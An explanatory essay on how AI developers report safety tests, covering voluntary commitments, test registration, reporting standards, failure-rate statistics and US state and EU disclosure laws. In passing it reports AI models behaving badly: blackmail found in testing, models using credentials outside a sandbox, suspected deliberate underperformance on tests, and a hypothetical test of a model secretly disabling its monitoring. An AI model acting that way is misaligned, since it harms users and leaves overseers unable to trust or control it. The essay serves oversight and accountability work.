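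Wang and colleagues quote the July 2023 wording, which limited the commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models a new one had to surpass. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every later flagship and also GPT-4.1, which OpenAI presented as a clear improvement on the GPT-4 generation. If it means the day of release, the commitments cover a model only if it surpasses everything already available, and OpenAI had a good case for excluding GPT-4.1 from them.

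Google's position was weaker. It had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and advertised its first place on a popular leaderboard, so the commitment arguably covered the model on either reading. Google's better defence was that the commitment set no deadline.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, under a different criterion. Their commitments covered models more powerful than each company's most advanced model at the time. This is easier to apply because nobody has to rank the whole industry's models, but it would let a company skip the report for any model slightly weaker than its best.

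The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which Google and OpenAI also signed, are broader and looser. The 16 signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment, and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The text does not mention system cards or release dates. The British lawmakers had a fair point about its purpose, but it is hard to identify a commitment in it that Google broke.

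In both sets of commitments, the company decides whether a release counts. Nobody was responsible for judging Google's description of its release as "experimental" or OpenAI's description of its own as "not a frontier model". Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on this publicly. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

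Both companies have since published system cards for products built on their models, which is more than most developers do. Staufer and colleagues found separate cards for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment, and noted that Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. It also found that both companies, like Anthropic and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if a model came close to their own red lines. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues, and state laws now set reporting deadlines for the largest developers.

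### Registering tests before running them

Even a careful comparison of a system card with a safety framework can miss unpublished tests, because frameworks usually name risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than individual tests. A developer could run six tests of biological knowledge, publish the two with the most reassuring results and truthfully say that it had tested for the risk.

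Registration is meant to close this gap. Before running a test, the developer adds an entry to a dated public list, giving the model, the task, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the score that would count as a bad result. It must later publish the result, explain why it is withholding it, or explain why the test never took place. If a developer has registered 40 tests and its system card reports 10, readers know there are 30 more to ask about, which is the number the buyer in Milgrom's model needed and did not have.

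Some entries would be risky to publish in advance. A detailed plan for a test on a particular pathogen could suggest ways to cause harm, and a developer that knew an outside evaluator's exact questions could train its model to pass the test. In these cases, the person registering the test can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan instead.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. The evaluator publishes the string before the test and the plan afterwards, and anyone can then hash the plan to confirm that it matches the string. The plan should include a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short plan and check each guess by hashing it.

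The hash proves that the plan wasn't changed, but it can't show whether the developer carried it out. A developer could also register ten plans with different pass marks and later reveal only the one its model passed. To prevent this, developers must reveal the plan behind every hash by a set date, if not to the public then to a regulator or another trusted outsider.

### What clinical trials show

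Medicine adopted registration because drug companies and researchers were favoring trials whose results they liked when deciding what to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) could measure the problem because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own records of 74 antidepressant studies. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. As a result, nearly every trial in the journals appeared to have succeeded.

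In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law required many trials to be registered on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and their results to be reported there, generally within a year of completion.

Many clinical trial sponsors have not met the legal requirement to report results on time. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, The Lancet, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the government, and sponsors that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few.

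These figures show that a legal duty needs enforcement. Because the trials were registered, DeVito and his colleagues could identify each of the about 1,500 trials with missing results, which nobody can do for AI safety tests. Their group also runs a website that names the sponsors of overdue trials.

Someone also has to compare the results with the plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 of the reports left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing it. The journals had endorsed guidelines against this.

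The precedent is weaker for AI, partly because a safety test is easier to run in secret than a drug trial. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and the approval of an ethics committee, whereas a developer can run a safety test on its own computers in an afternoon and then register it only if the model passes. Good journals also refused to publish unregistered trials, but a frontier developer does not need to publish in a journal. Outsiders would need to check the list of registered tests against the developer's internal records, at least occasionally, and a regulator or large customers would have to refuse to count unregistered tests as evidence of safety.

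A badly designed register could also discourage the kind of testing that found Claude's blackmail. Researchers often don't know in advance what they are looking for, so they try many scenarios on many unfinished versions of a model. Registering every attempt would create too much paperwork. A more sensible rule would require registration only for tests that a developer will use to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or is safe to release. Researchers could run other tests as freely as they do now and label the results exploratory. But a developer shouldn't be able to leave an alarming result out of the system card just because nobody had registered the test.

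## Writing a test report that outsiders can check

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 had scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as its older model o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer to a question rather than just one. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the version OpenAI used may have been too easy to show the difference.

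OpenAI had done most things right. It ran the test, published the score and stated the answer format. SecureBio had not yet recommended the harder version. But anyone who relied on the score would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Readers needed more information about what the score meant, which registering the test in advance would not have provided.

Two groups have proposed standards for what developers should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database that shows which details are missing from published results on AI tests of all kinds.

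### Which model, and with which safeguards

A report should identify the exact model version that the testers used. An earlier version is often less capable, so its results can make the released model look safer than it is. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether the tested and released versions are identical and, if not, to estimate how much their capabilities differ.

The estimate can be rough. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released in November 2026. From that fact alone, readers can tell that METR's results are more likely to overstate than understate the released model's research ability.

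The report should also give results with the safeguards on and with them off. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) asked four models harmless chemistry questions that test for dangerous knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

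Reporting only the knowledge scores would have made those two models look equally risky. With only the compliance rates, o1 would have looked much like Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but answered only 45% of the questions correctly. o1 would be more useful than Gemini to somebody who got around the safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues had to use harmless questions because they had no access to models without safeguards. Developers have that access, but in 2025 most reported results either with safeguards or without them, not both. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, and Google had reported Gemini 1.5's results only with safeguards on.

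McCaslin and colleagues point out that models sometimes score lower with their safeguards turned off, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. When the scores with and without safeguards differ, the higher one is the better guide to what the model can do.

Clearly labeling test conditions prevents misreadings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Readers can take this result as a warning about what happens if the safeguards fail, but without the label they might think it described the product on sale.

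### How hard the testers tried

A low score may only mean that the testers gave up early, because models often do better with clearer instructions, software tools, repeated attempts or more computing time. Testers call these efforts to improve performance elicitation. Reed and colleagues examined the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found no test for which the developer had described the elicitation in full.

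Reed and colleagues suggest that when the details could help attackers or competitors, developers publish what they can and give the rest to an independent third party, which would publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice.

Testers have a harder time drawing out a model's abilities if the model can tell it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, more often than earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on some biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz worried that they might be underperforming on purpose, though he had no specific evidence. A developer could help readers judge the results by reporting how often the model appeared to recognise the test and whether it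 scored differently when it did.

### Twenty clean runs or a hundred

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards let through fewer than 5% of requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. Testers send 20 such requests, and the safeguards block every one. This result doesn't establish the claim, because safeguards that let through 10% of such requests would still block 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

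A clean result, meaning no failures in n runs, supports an upper bound on the true failure rate p. The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would be even less likely.

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs: 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

For 100 runs: 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

Only the 100 clean runs support a claim of "below 5%", for which the developer would need at least 59 clean runs. With 100 runs, one failure would put the upper bound at about 4.7%, which still supports the claim, but two would put it at about 6.2%, which does not.

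The calculation depends on several assumptions, and readers can check them only if the report describes how the testers chose and counted the runs:

- The runs are independent. If the testers sent 20 requests five times each, and the safeguards always treat the same request the same way, they really have 20 results and the bound is back to 14%.
- The requests resemble the ones that attackers would send. A hundred blunt requests reveal little about how the safeguards would handle a clever jailbreak.
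- The model and its safeguards behave the same way in the test as they do in use.
- The testers fixed the number of runs in advance and counted all of them. Testers who start again after every failure will eventually get 100 clean runs from almost any safeguard.
- The graders notice every failure.

Even a valid upper bound on the failure rate may not be very reassuring. If safeguards fail 3% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The time a skilled team took to break the safeguards, such as the six hours AISI's experts needed with GPT-5.5, is a more useful measure of how well they hold up against determined attackers.

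Sample size also matters when comparing models. Anthropic ran several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If the scenarios were independent, the 3.1% and 3.3% figures each have a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points. Mythos 5.2 was clearly better than Mythos 5.1, but its lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance.

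### Baselines and thresholds

Google's system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. One of those comparisons was skewed in Gemini's favor, because the experts had taken the harder version of SecureBio's virology test. A report should therefore also explain its human baseline, including who the people were and whether they took the same test as the model.

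Comparing a model with another model is a weaker substitute for comparing it with human experts. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Anthropic was right to give the number of vulnerabilities and to state that the safeguards were disabled, because this shows that refusals don't explain the lower score. But the comparison doesn't show how a human expert would have done. The vulnerabilities were also already public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

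Even with a good baseline, a developer that has already seen the score can usually find a reason not to be alarmed. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to state which scores would suggest that the model has the dangerous ability, which would suggest that it doesn't, and whether they chose these scores before running the test. In their hypothetical example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert ability. If the model scores higher, the developer would have to do more testing, because the score is only weak evidence of danger. Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

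None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues studied specified what evidence would have changed the developer's overall conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how these would combine.

Developers can fairly object that the science is young and that they must weigh many imperfect tests together. A rigid pass mark could force them into a decision that nobody thinks is right. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk. Developers could still depart from it, but would have to explain why.

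### Dropped runs and the final decision

Testers have to discard some results because software crashes, questions turn out to have two right answers, or graders disagree about what counts as a success. But discarded runs can change the conclusion. Suppose testers run 100 attempts, discard eight that crashed and report no failures in the other 92. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3.2%. If the eight crashes happened after the safeguards had failed, however, the observed failure rate is 8%. The report should list what the testers dropped and why, including whole tests they abandoned.

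A test report should also explain how the developer used the scores to reach its decision, including which results mattered most. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does this well by separating the tests used to assess each biological threshold from "additional informational assessments", so a reader who wants to challenge OpenAI's conclusion knows which tests to check first.

McCaslin and colleagues would also have developers report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what they meant. A developer that got its final scores the night before a launch probably did not consider them carefully.

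### STREAM and Evaluation Cards compared

STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. The information has to be in the system card itself, so that readers don't have to search other papers for it. Developers may leave out hazardous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them. The standard measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a thorough account of a bad test or a dangerous model could get full marks.

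Reuel and colleagues didn't want Evaluation Cards to be another form for developers to fill in, so their software, which does not grade anyone, collects results that are already public and marks the gaps.

| Item | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, and how it differs from the released one | One standard name for each model, with its release date |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on during the test | Part of the wider framework, under "mitigations" |
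| Elicitation | Enough detail to judge the testers' methods | Basic settings, such as the limit on output length |
| Runs and uncertainty | Number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | A warning when scores differ by more than 5%, with no allowance for chance |
| Human baseline | Who took part and how they did, or why there is no baseline | Part of the wider framework, under "baselines" |
| Result that would cross the threshold | Score ranges, and whether the developer set them beforehand | A link to a registered plan |
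| Dropped tests | How testers chose a subset of questions, but no list of unreported tests | Missing details of published results, but no list of unreported tests |
| From score to decision | The conclusion, the evidence for it and any disagreements | Plain-language notes on what the test measures |

Neither standard would reveal a test that the developer never mentioned, so both work best alongside a register.

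Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three system cards and looked for the best practice on each of 23 criteria. At least one card fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight, but none met the other seven, which included giving an example question. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude Opus 4 card at least partly met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met five of 19, so developers could improve a lot just by copying each other.

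The trial was small, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM. But they sent their assessments to the companies for comment, and two of them usually scored each test separately before comparing results. The developers had published their cards before STREAM existed, so the trial shows what the cards lacked but not whether developers would find the standard workable. Other companies would probably have scored worse. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that Meta reported testing Llama 4 for chemical and biological risks but gave no numbers, and that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no such tests for their models.

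Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Only 1.8% of model-test pairs had results from more than one party. Independent repetition matters because, when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

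Some of these gaps may come from the way the software collects results. The median test had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for, but they had matched detailed background information to only 211 of their 635 tests. Most of the results also come from general tests of ability, not the dangerous-capability tests in system cards. The database is good for spotting patterns across the industry, but STREAM is more useful for deciding whether to believe a particular safety claim, because its criteria cover the threshold and the developer's reasoning.

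### Marking a claim about Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for everyone, and Mythos is for approved organisations that need fewer restrictions on biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross its CB-2 capability threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, a model crosses CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

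Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Each problem had 16 participants, and graders scored the teams' reports. STREAM doesn't formally cover this kind of human study, but the same questions apply.

Judging by the passages from the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's reasoning is strong. No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic explained that Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. These are plausible reasons to think that the model can't replace an expert. Anthropic also published evidence against that conclusion. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would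 have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

The claim earns about half marks for elicitation. Giving the model to teams that included specialists is a serious attempt to find out what it can do. But, as Anthropic rightly disclosed, the teams reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model, so a better-equipped team might get further.

The sample was small. Even if all 32 participants had written separate reports and none had scored above 3, the upper bound on the share of similar attempts scoring above 3 would be about 9%. Participants worked in teams, so there were probably fewer reports, which would make the bound higher. The baseline is also weak because it relies on opinion. Most participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, but a control group would have been better evidence.

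The biggest gap is the lack of a stated threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but he wanted to know what higher number would have made Anthropic decide that it did. The threshold matters because the published numbers support different conclusions. Doing 15 days' work in 16 hours, or two working days, would be more than a sevenfold speed-up, but the feasibility scores were low. Anthropic evidently gave more weight to the feasibility scores, but readers can't tell how high they would have to be to change its conclusion.

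Comparisons with earlier models don't fill this gap. On 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later it reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and Mowshowitz described the Mythos 5.2 results as another modest improvement. A series of modest improvements can eventually carry a model across a threshold, and nobody will notice if each system card covers only the latest step. The threshold can also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists an update to the one for novel weapons. Anthropic could have made the Mythos 5.2 claim much easier to check by writing down before the exercise what would count as evidence that the model had crossed CB-2, such as a feasibility score of 6 from any team.

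## Setting the legal duty to publish

Anthropic published far more about Mythos 5.2 than the law required. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its test results when it releases a model, but doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be. A developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the group favoured "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability". State senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53 to follow that advice. New York and Illinois passed their own versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three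 states use "the same core regulatory template".

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and manage their risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter covers test reports. Most of the leading Western developers signed that chapter, but Meta refused.

Much of the wording is identical in three state texts: AGORA's database copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU rules differ on almost every point.

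| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report test results | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
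| Trigger | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Same as California | Same as California | Putting a model on the EU market |
| Deadline | By release | By release | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Detail | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries in machine-readable form | Full relevant results for the regulator, at most a summary for the public |
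| Models used only inside the company | Regular summaries of any risk assessment, to the state in confidence | Same as California | Same as California | Mostly outside the rules until the model goes on the market |
| Who receives the release report | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public |
| What developers may withhold | Trade secrets and details that threaten security or public safety, with a reason | Same as California | Same as California, but auditors see the unredacted text | From the public, sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards; from the AI Office, almost nothing |

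### Who has to report

Under the three state laws, a company is a "frontier developer" if it uses more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish anything about their safety tests. Other frontier developers must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

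The revenue requirement could exempt a dangerous model. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but few customers could train a model as capable as OpenAI's without having to publish any test results. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but this start-up would be at the frontier despite its size. Amendments to the bill limited the safety framework requirement to large frontier developers and simplified what developers had to disclose, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

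Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. But a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, which is an advantage. The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, has no revenue requirement, and lets the European Commission add models that fall below the threshold. Its rules therefore cover more companies, including some whose models are well behind the frontier.

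Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. This leaves out many makers of AI agents, even though tests of the underlying model can miss an agent's dangers.

These definitions will need updating as the technology changes. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update them by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. New York gave more power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. That office can consider additional publication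 requirements without a new statute.

### What counts as a release

In all three states, a developer must publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available for use by anyone outside the company, however it describes the release. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its test summaries on the day it released the "experimental" version. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would have depended on how much computing power went into the model, which OpenAI has not published.

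Releasing a model to a few chosen customers also triggers the duty to publish. The laws exempt access given to outsiders whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which is sensible because third-party evaluators need access before the report is ready. But a developer could try to stretch the exemption by giving early customers a model for months and calling them testers.

The duty is harder to apply to model updates. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it sets the criteria for a substantial change in its own safety framework. A developer with a high threshold could release a long series of modest improvements without another report. The EU Code partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

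The states' deadline would have prevented Google's 22-day delay. But developers can publish the report at the moment of release, so outsiders may have no time to object before people start using the model. A waiting period would give critics time to find mistakes, but it would also delay useful models and fixes to existing ones.

National Law Review (2026) reports that Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that many of its main requirements start a year later. The requirement to publish a safety framework starts in 2028, but the clause on transparency reports sets no later date. Developers therefore seem required to publish these reports from 2027, including summaries of tests under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require them to have. This should matter little in practice, because SB 53 already requires the largest developers to have a framework.

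### Summaries or full results

None of the four regimes requires developers to publish full test results. The state laws require large developers to summarise four things:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under their safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
- what else they did to follow the framework.

A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty. The developer doesn't have to state which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the testers made or how human experts did on the same test. Without these details, readers usually can't tell what a score means. New York, unlike California, requires developers to describe their safety frameworks "in detail", but that requirement doesn't apply to the test summaries. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, which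 should help databases such as Evaluation Cards but won't add information the developer left out.

California legislators considered requiring more than a summary. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that companies would have to publish their "risk evaluations in redacted form". A redacted evaluation would have been the company's own document with some passages removed, whereas a summary is a new document whose contents the company chooses.

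The duty also covers only catastrophic risks. All three laws define these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

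Developers can therefore leave out tests for sycophancy or for everyday harm to users. They may also be able to leave out tests of how well a model helps a human hacker, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. The EU Code's list of risks is broader and includes harmful manipulation and cyber offence in general.

The Code requires much more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. Before putting a model on the market, a developer prepares a report for the AI Office with all the test results relevant to systemic risk. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each test, what it did to draw out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these exist. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can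 judge the results itself. The AI Act still requires developers that haven't signed the Code to document their test results and provide the documentation when the AI Office asks.

The public gets much less information than the regulator. Developers that follow the Code publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can skip it for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. European citizens therefore have a weaker right to a public report than Californians do, even though a European regulator may know much more about a model's tests than a Californian one.

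### Models used only inside the company

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Developers use their most capable systems to write code and do research, and one of these could escape its controls or help an employee do harm before it is released. SB 53 requires no public report on an unreleased model, including GPT-6.1 Astra for as long as OpenAI holds it back.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to any change. The wording doesn't itself require a new assessment each quarter, but developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess risks from internal use.

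An earlier version of the bill appears to have made this information public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an August 2025 draft with a provision called "internal use assessment publication". The final law exempts these summaries from public records requests because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

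That is a good reason to keep parts of the summaries secret, but a weaker one for hiding the number of assessments, their dates or their general conclusions. California's office will publish anonymous yearly figures on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to publish even a count of the internal-use summaries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company found nothing serious or assessed nothing.

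### What developers may withhold

Developers have four main reasons to withhold test details, and each has a different remedy:

- **Hazardous detail.** A test of whether a model can help with a pathogen may produce instructions that work. The public needs to know roughly how well the model did, but not the instructions.
- **Security.** A report that explains how testers broke a safeguard helps others to do the same. This reason may expire once the developer has fixed the weakness.
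- **Trade secrets.** Details of how a developer trained the model or got the best performance from it could help competitors. The overall score usually reveals much less.
- **Test contamination.** Later models may train on published questions, so a developer can keep the questions private and still publish the scores.

The first reason is the strongest, because nobody can take back dangerous instructions after publishing them. Usually, none of the four justifies hiding that a test took place, though there may be exceptions, such as a test based on secret intelligence about a particular weapon.

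The state laws allow redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Preventing test contamination isn't on the list, although a developer could argue that private test questions are trade secrets. For each redaction, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the redacted information for five years.

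These are sensible rules, but they apply only to information that a developer removes from a document. A developer that never includes a result in its summary has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to give a reason, and the rule on keeping the information doesn't clearly apply. A more cautious developer that writes a full report and blacks out two sentences has to justify itself in public, which it could have avoided by writing a vague report.

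A tiered system could protect sensitive details without making the public rely on the developer's own summary. The public would get a short entry for every test, with the result and a reason for anything missing. Vetted researchers would get the methods, sample tasks and detailed scores under a confidentiality agreement, but they could publish their conclusions. The government would get the full report, including the hazardous parts.

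No regime in the table has all three tiers. The states require the public summary and the reasons for redactions, but they don't automatically receive the full results of tests on released models. The EU requires the full report for government but gives the public no firm right to a summary. Illinois comes closer than the other states because, from 2028, independent auditors will see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though they may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies.

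No jurisdiction has the tier for vetted researchers, though the EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for social media by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. For AI tests, the main difficulty would be choosing the researchers. A developer might choose friendly ones, so a regulator should probably choose them instead. Each extra reader also increases the chance of a leak, and a university department may not be able to store dangerous biological information safely. The researchers could review such material on the developer's premises, as the auditors in Illinois might.

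### One worrying result in five

Suppose a large developer called Tarn Labs releases a model, Tarn 3, in California. Its safety framework promises to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The company runs five tests:

1. On multiple-choice biology questions, Tarn 3 scores 62%, compared with 60% for Tarn 2.
2. In a planning exercise without safeguards, experts judge that 14 of Tarn 3's 40 laboratory plans would help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. Only 3 of Tarn 2's 40 plans were that good.
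3. Tarn 3 fails all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network on its own.
4. In 100 tasks where it could secretly disable its monitoring, it never does.
5. An outside firm spends 40 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

The second result is worrying because the share of useful plans has risen from 7.5% to 35%, which is unlikely to be chance. But the company defines its biological threshold as "a significant increase in a beginner's ability to produce a weapon" and gives no number. Tarn's managers decide that the model hasn't crossed it, because the multiple-choice score hardly changed and the safeguards held.

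Tarn then publishes a system card. In it, the company reports that it assessed Tarn 3 for the three risks in its framework, that the model showed "some improvement on biology tasks" and crossed no capability threshold, and that an outside firm tested the safeguards. Tarn also includes the release date, intended uses and other basic facts.

From this, the public would learn which risks Tarn considered, what it concluded and that outsiders were involved in some way. They wouldn't learn that there were five tests, that one went badly, or how big the jump was. They also wouldn't know that Tarn's conclusion depended heavily on its safeguards, which somebody with more than 40 hours might still break.

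It is unclear whether this card would satisfy SB 53. The law requires a summary of the "results of those assessments", and California's attorney general could argue that "some improvement" doesn't summarise a nearly fivefold increase. The law also bars large developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and Tarn's managers sincerely believe their conclusion. They would face much greater legal risk if the card claimed that no test had given cause for concern.

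Small changes to the story would change what Tarn has to disclose. If its staff had run the planning exercise out of curiosity rather than under the framework, Tarn wouldn't have to summarise the result. If Tarn used the model only internally, it would send a summary of any risk assessment to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public would see nothing. If Tarn's revenue the year before had been $400 million, it would have to publish only the basic facts. If it had included the planning score and then redacted it, readers would at least know that a result was missing and why.

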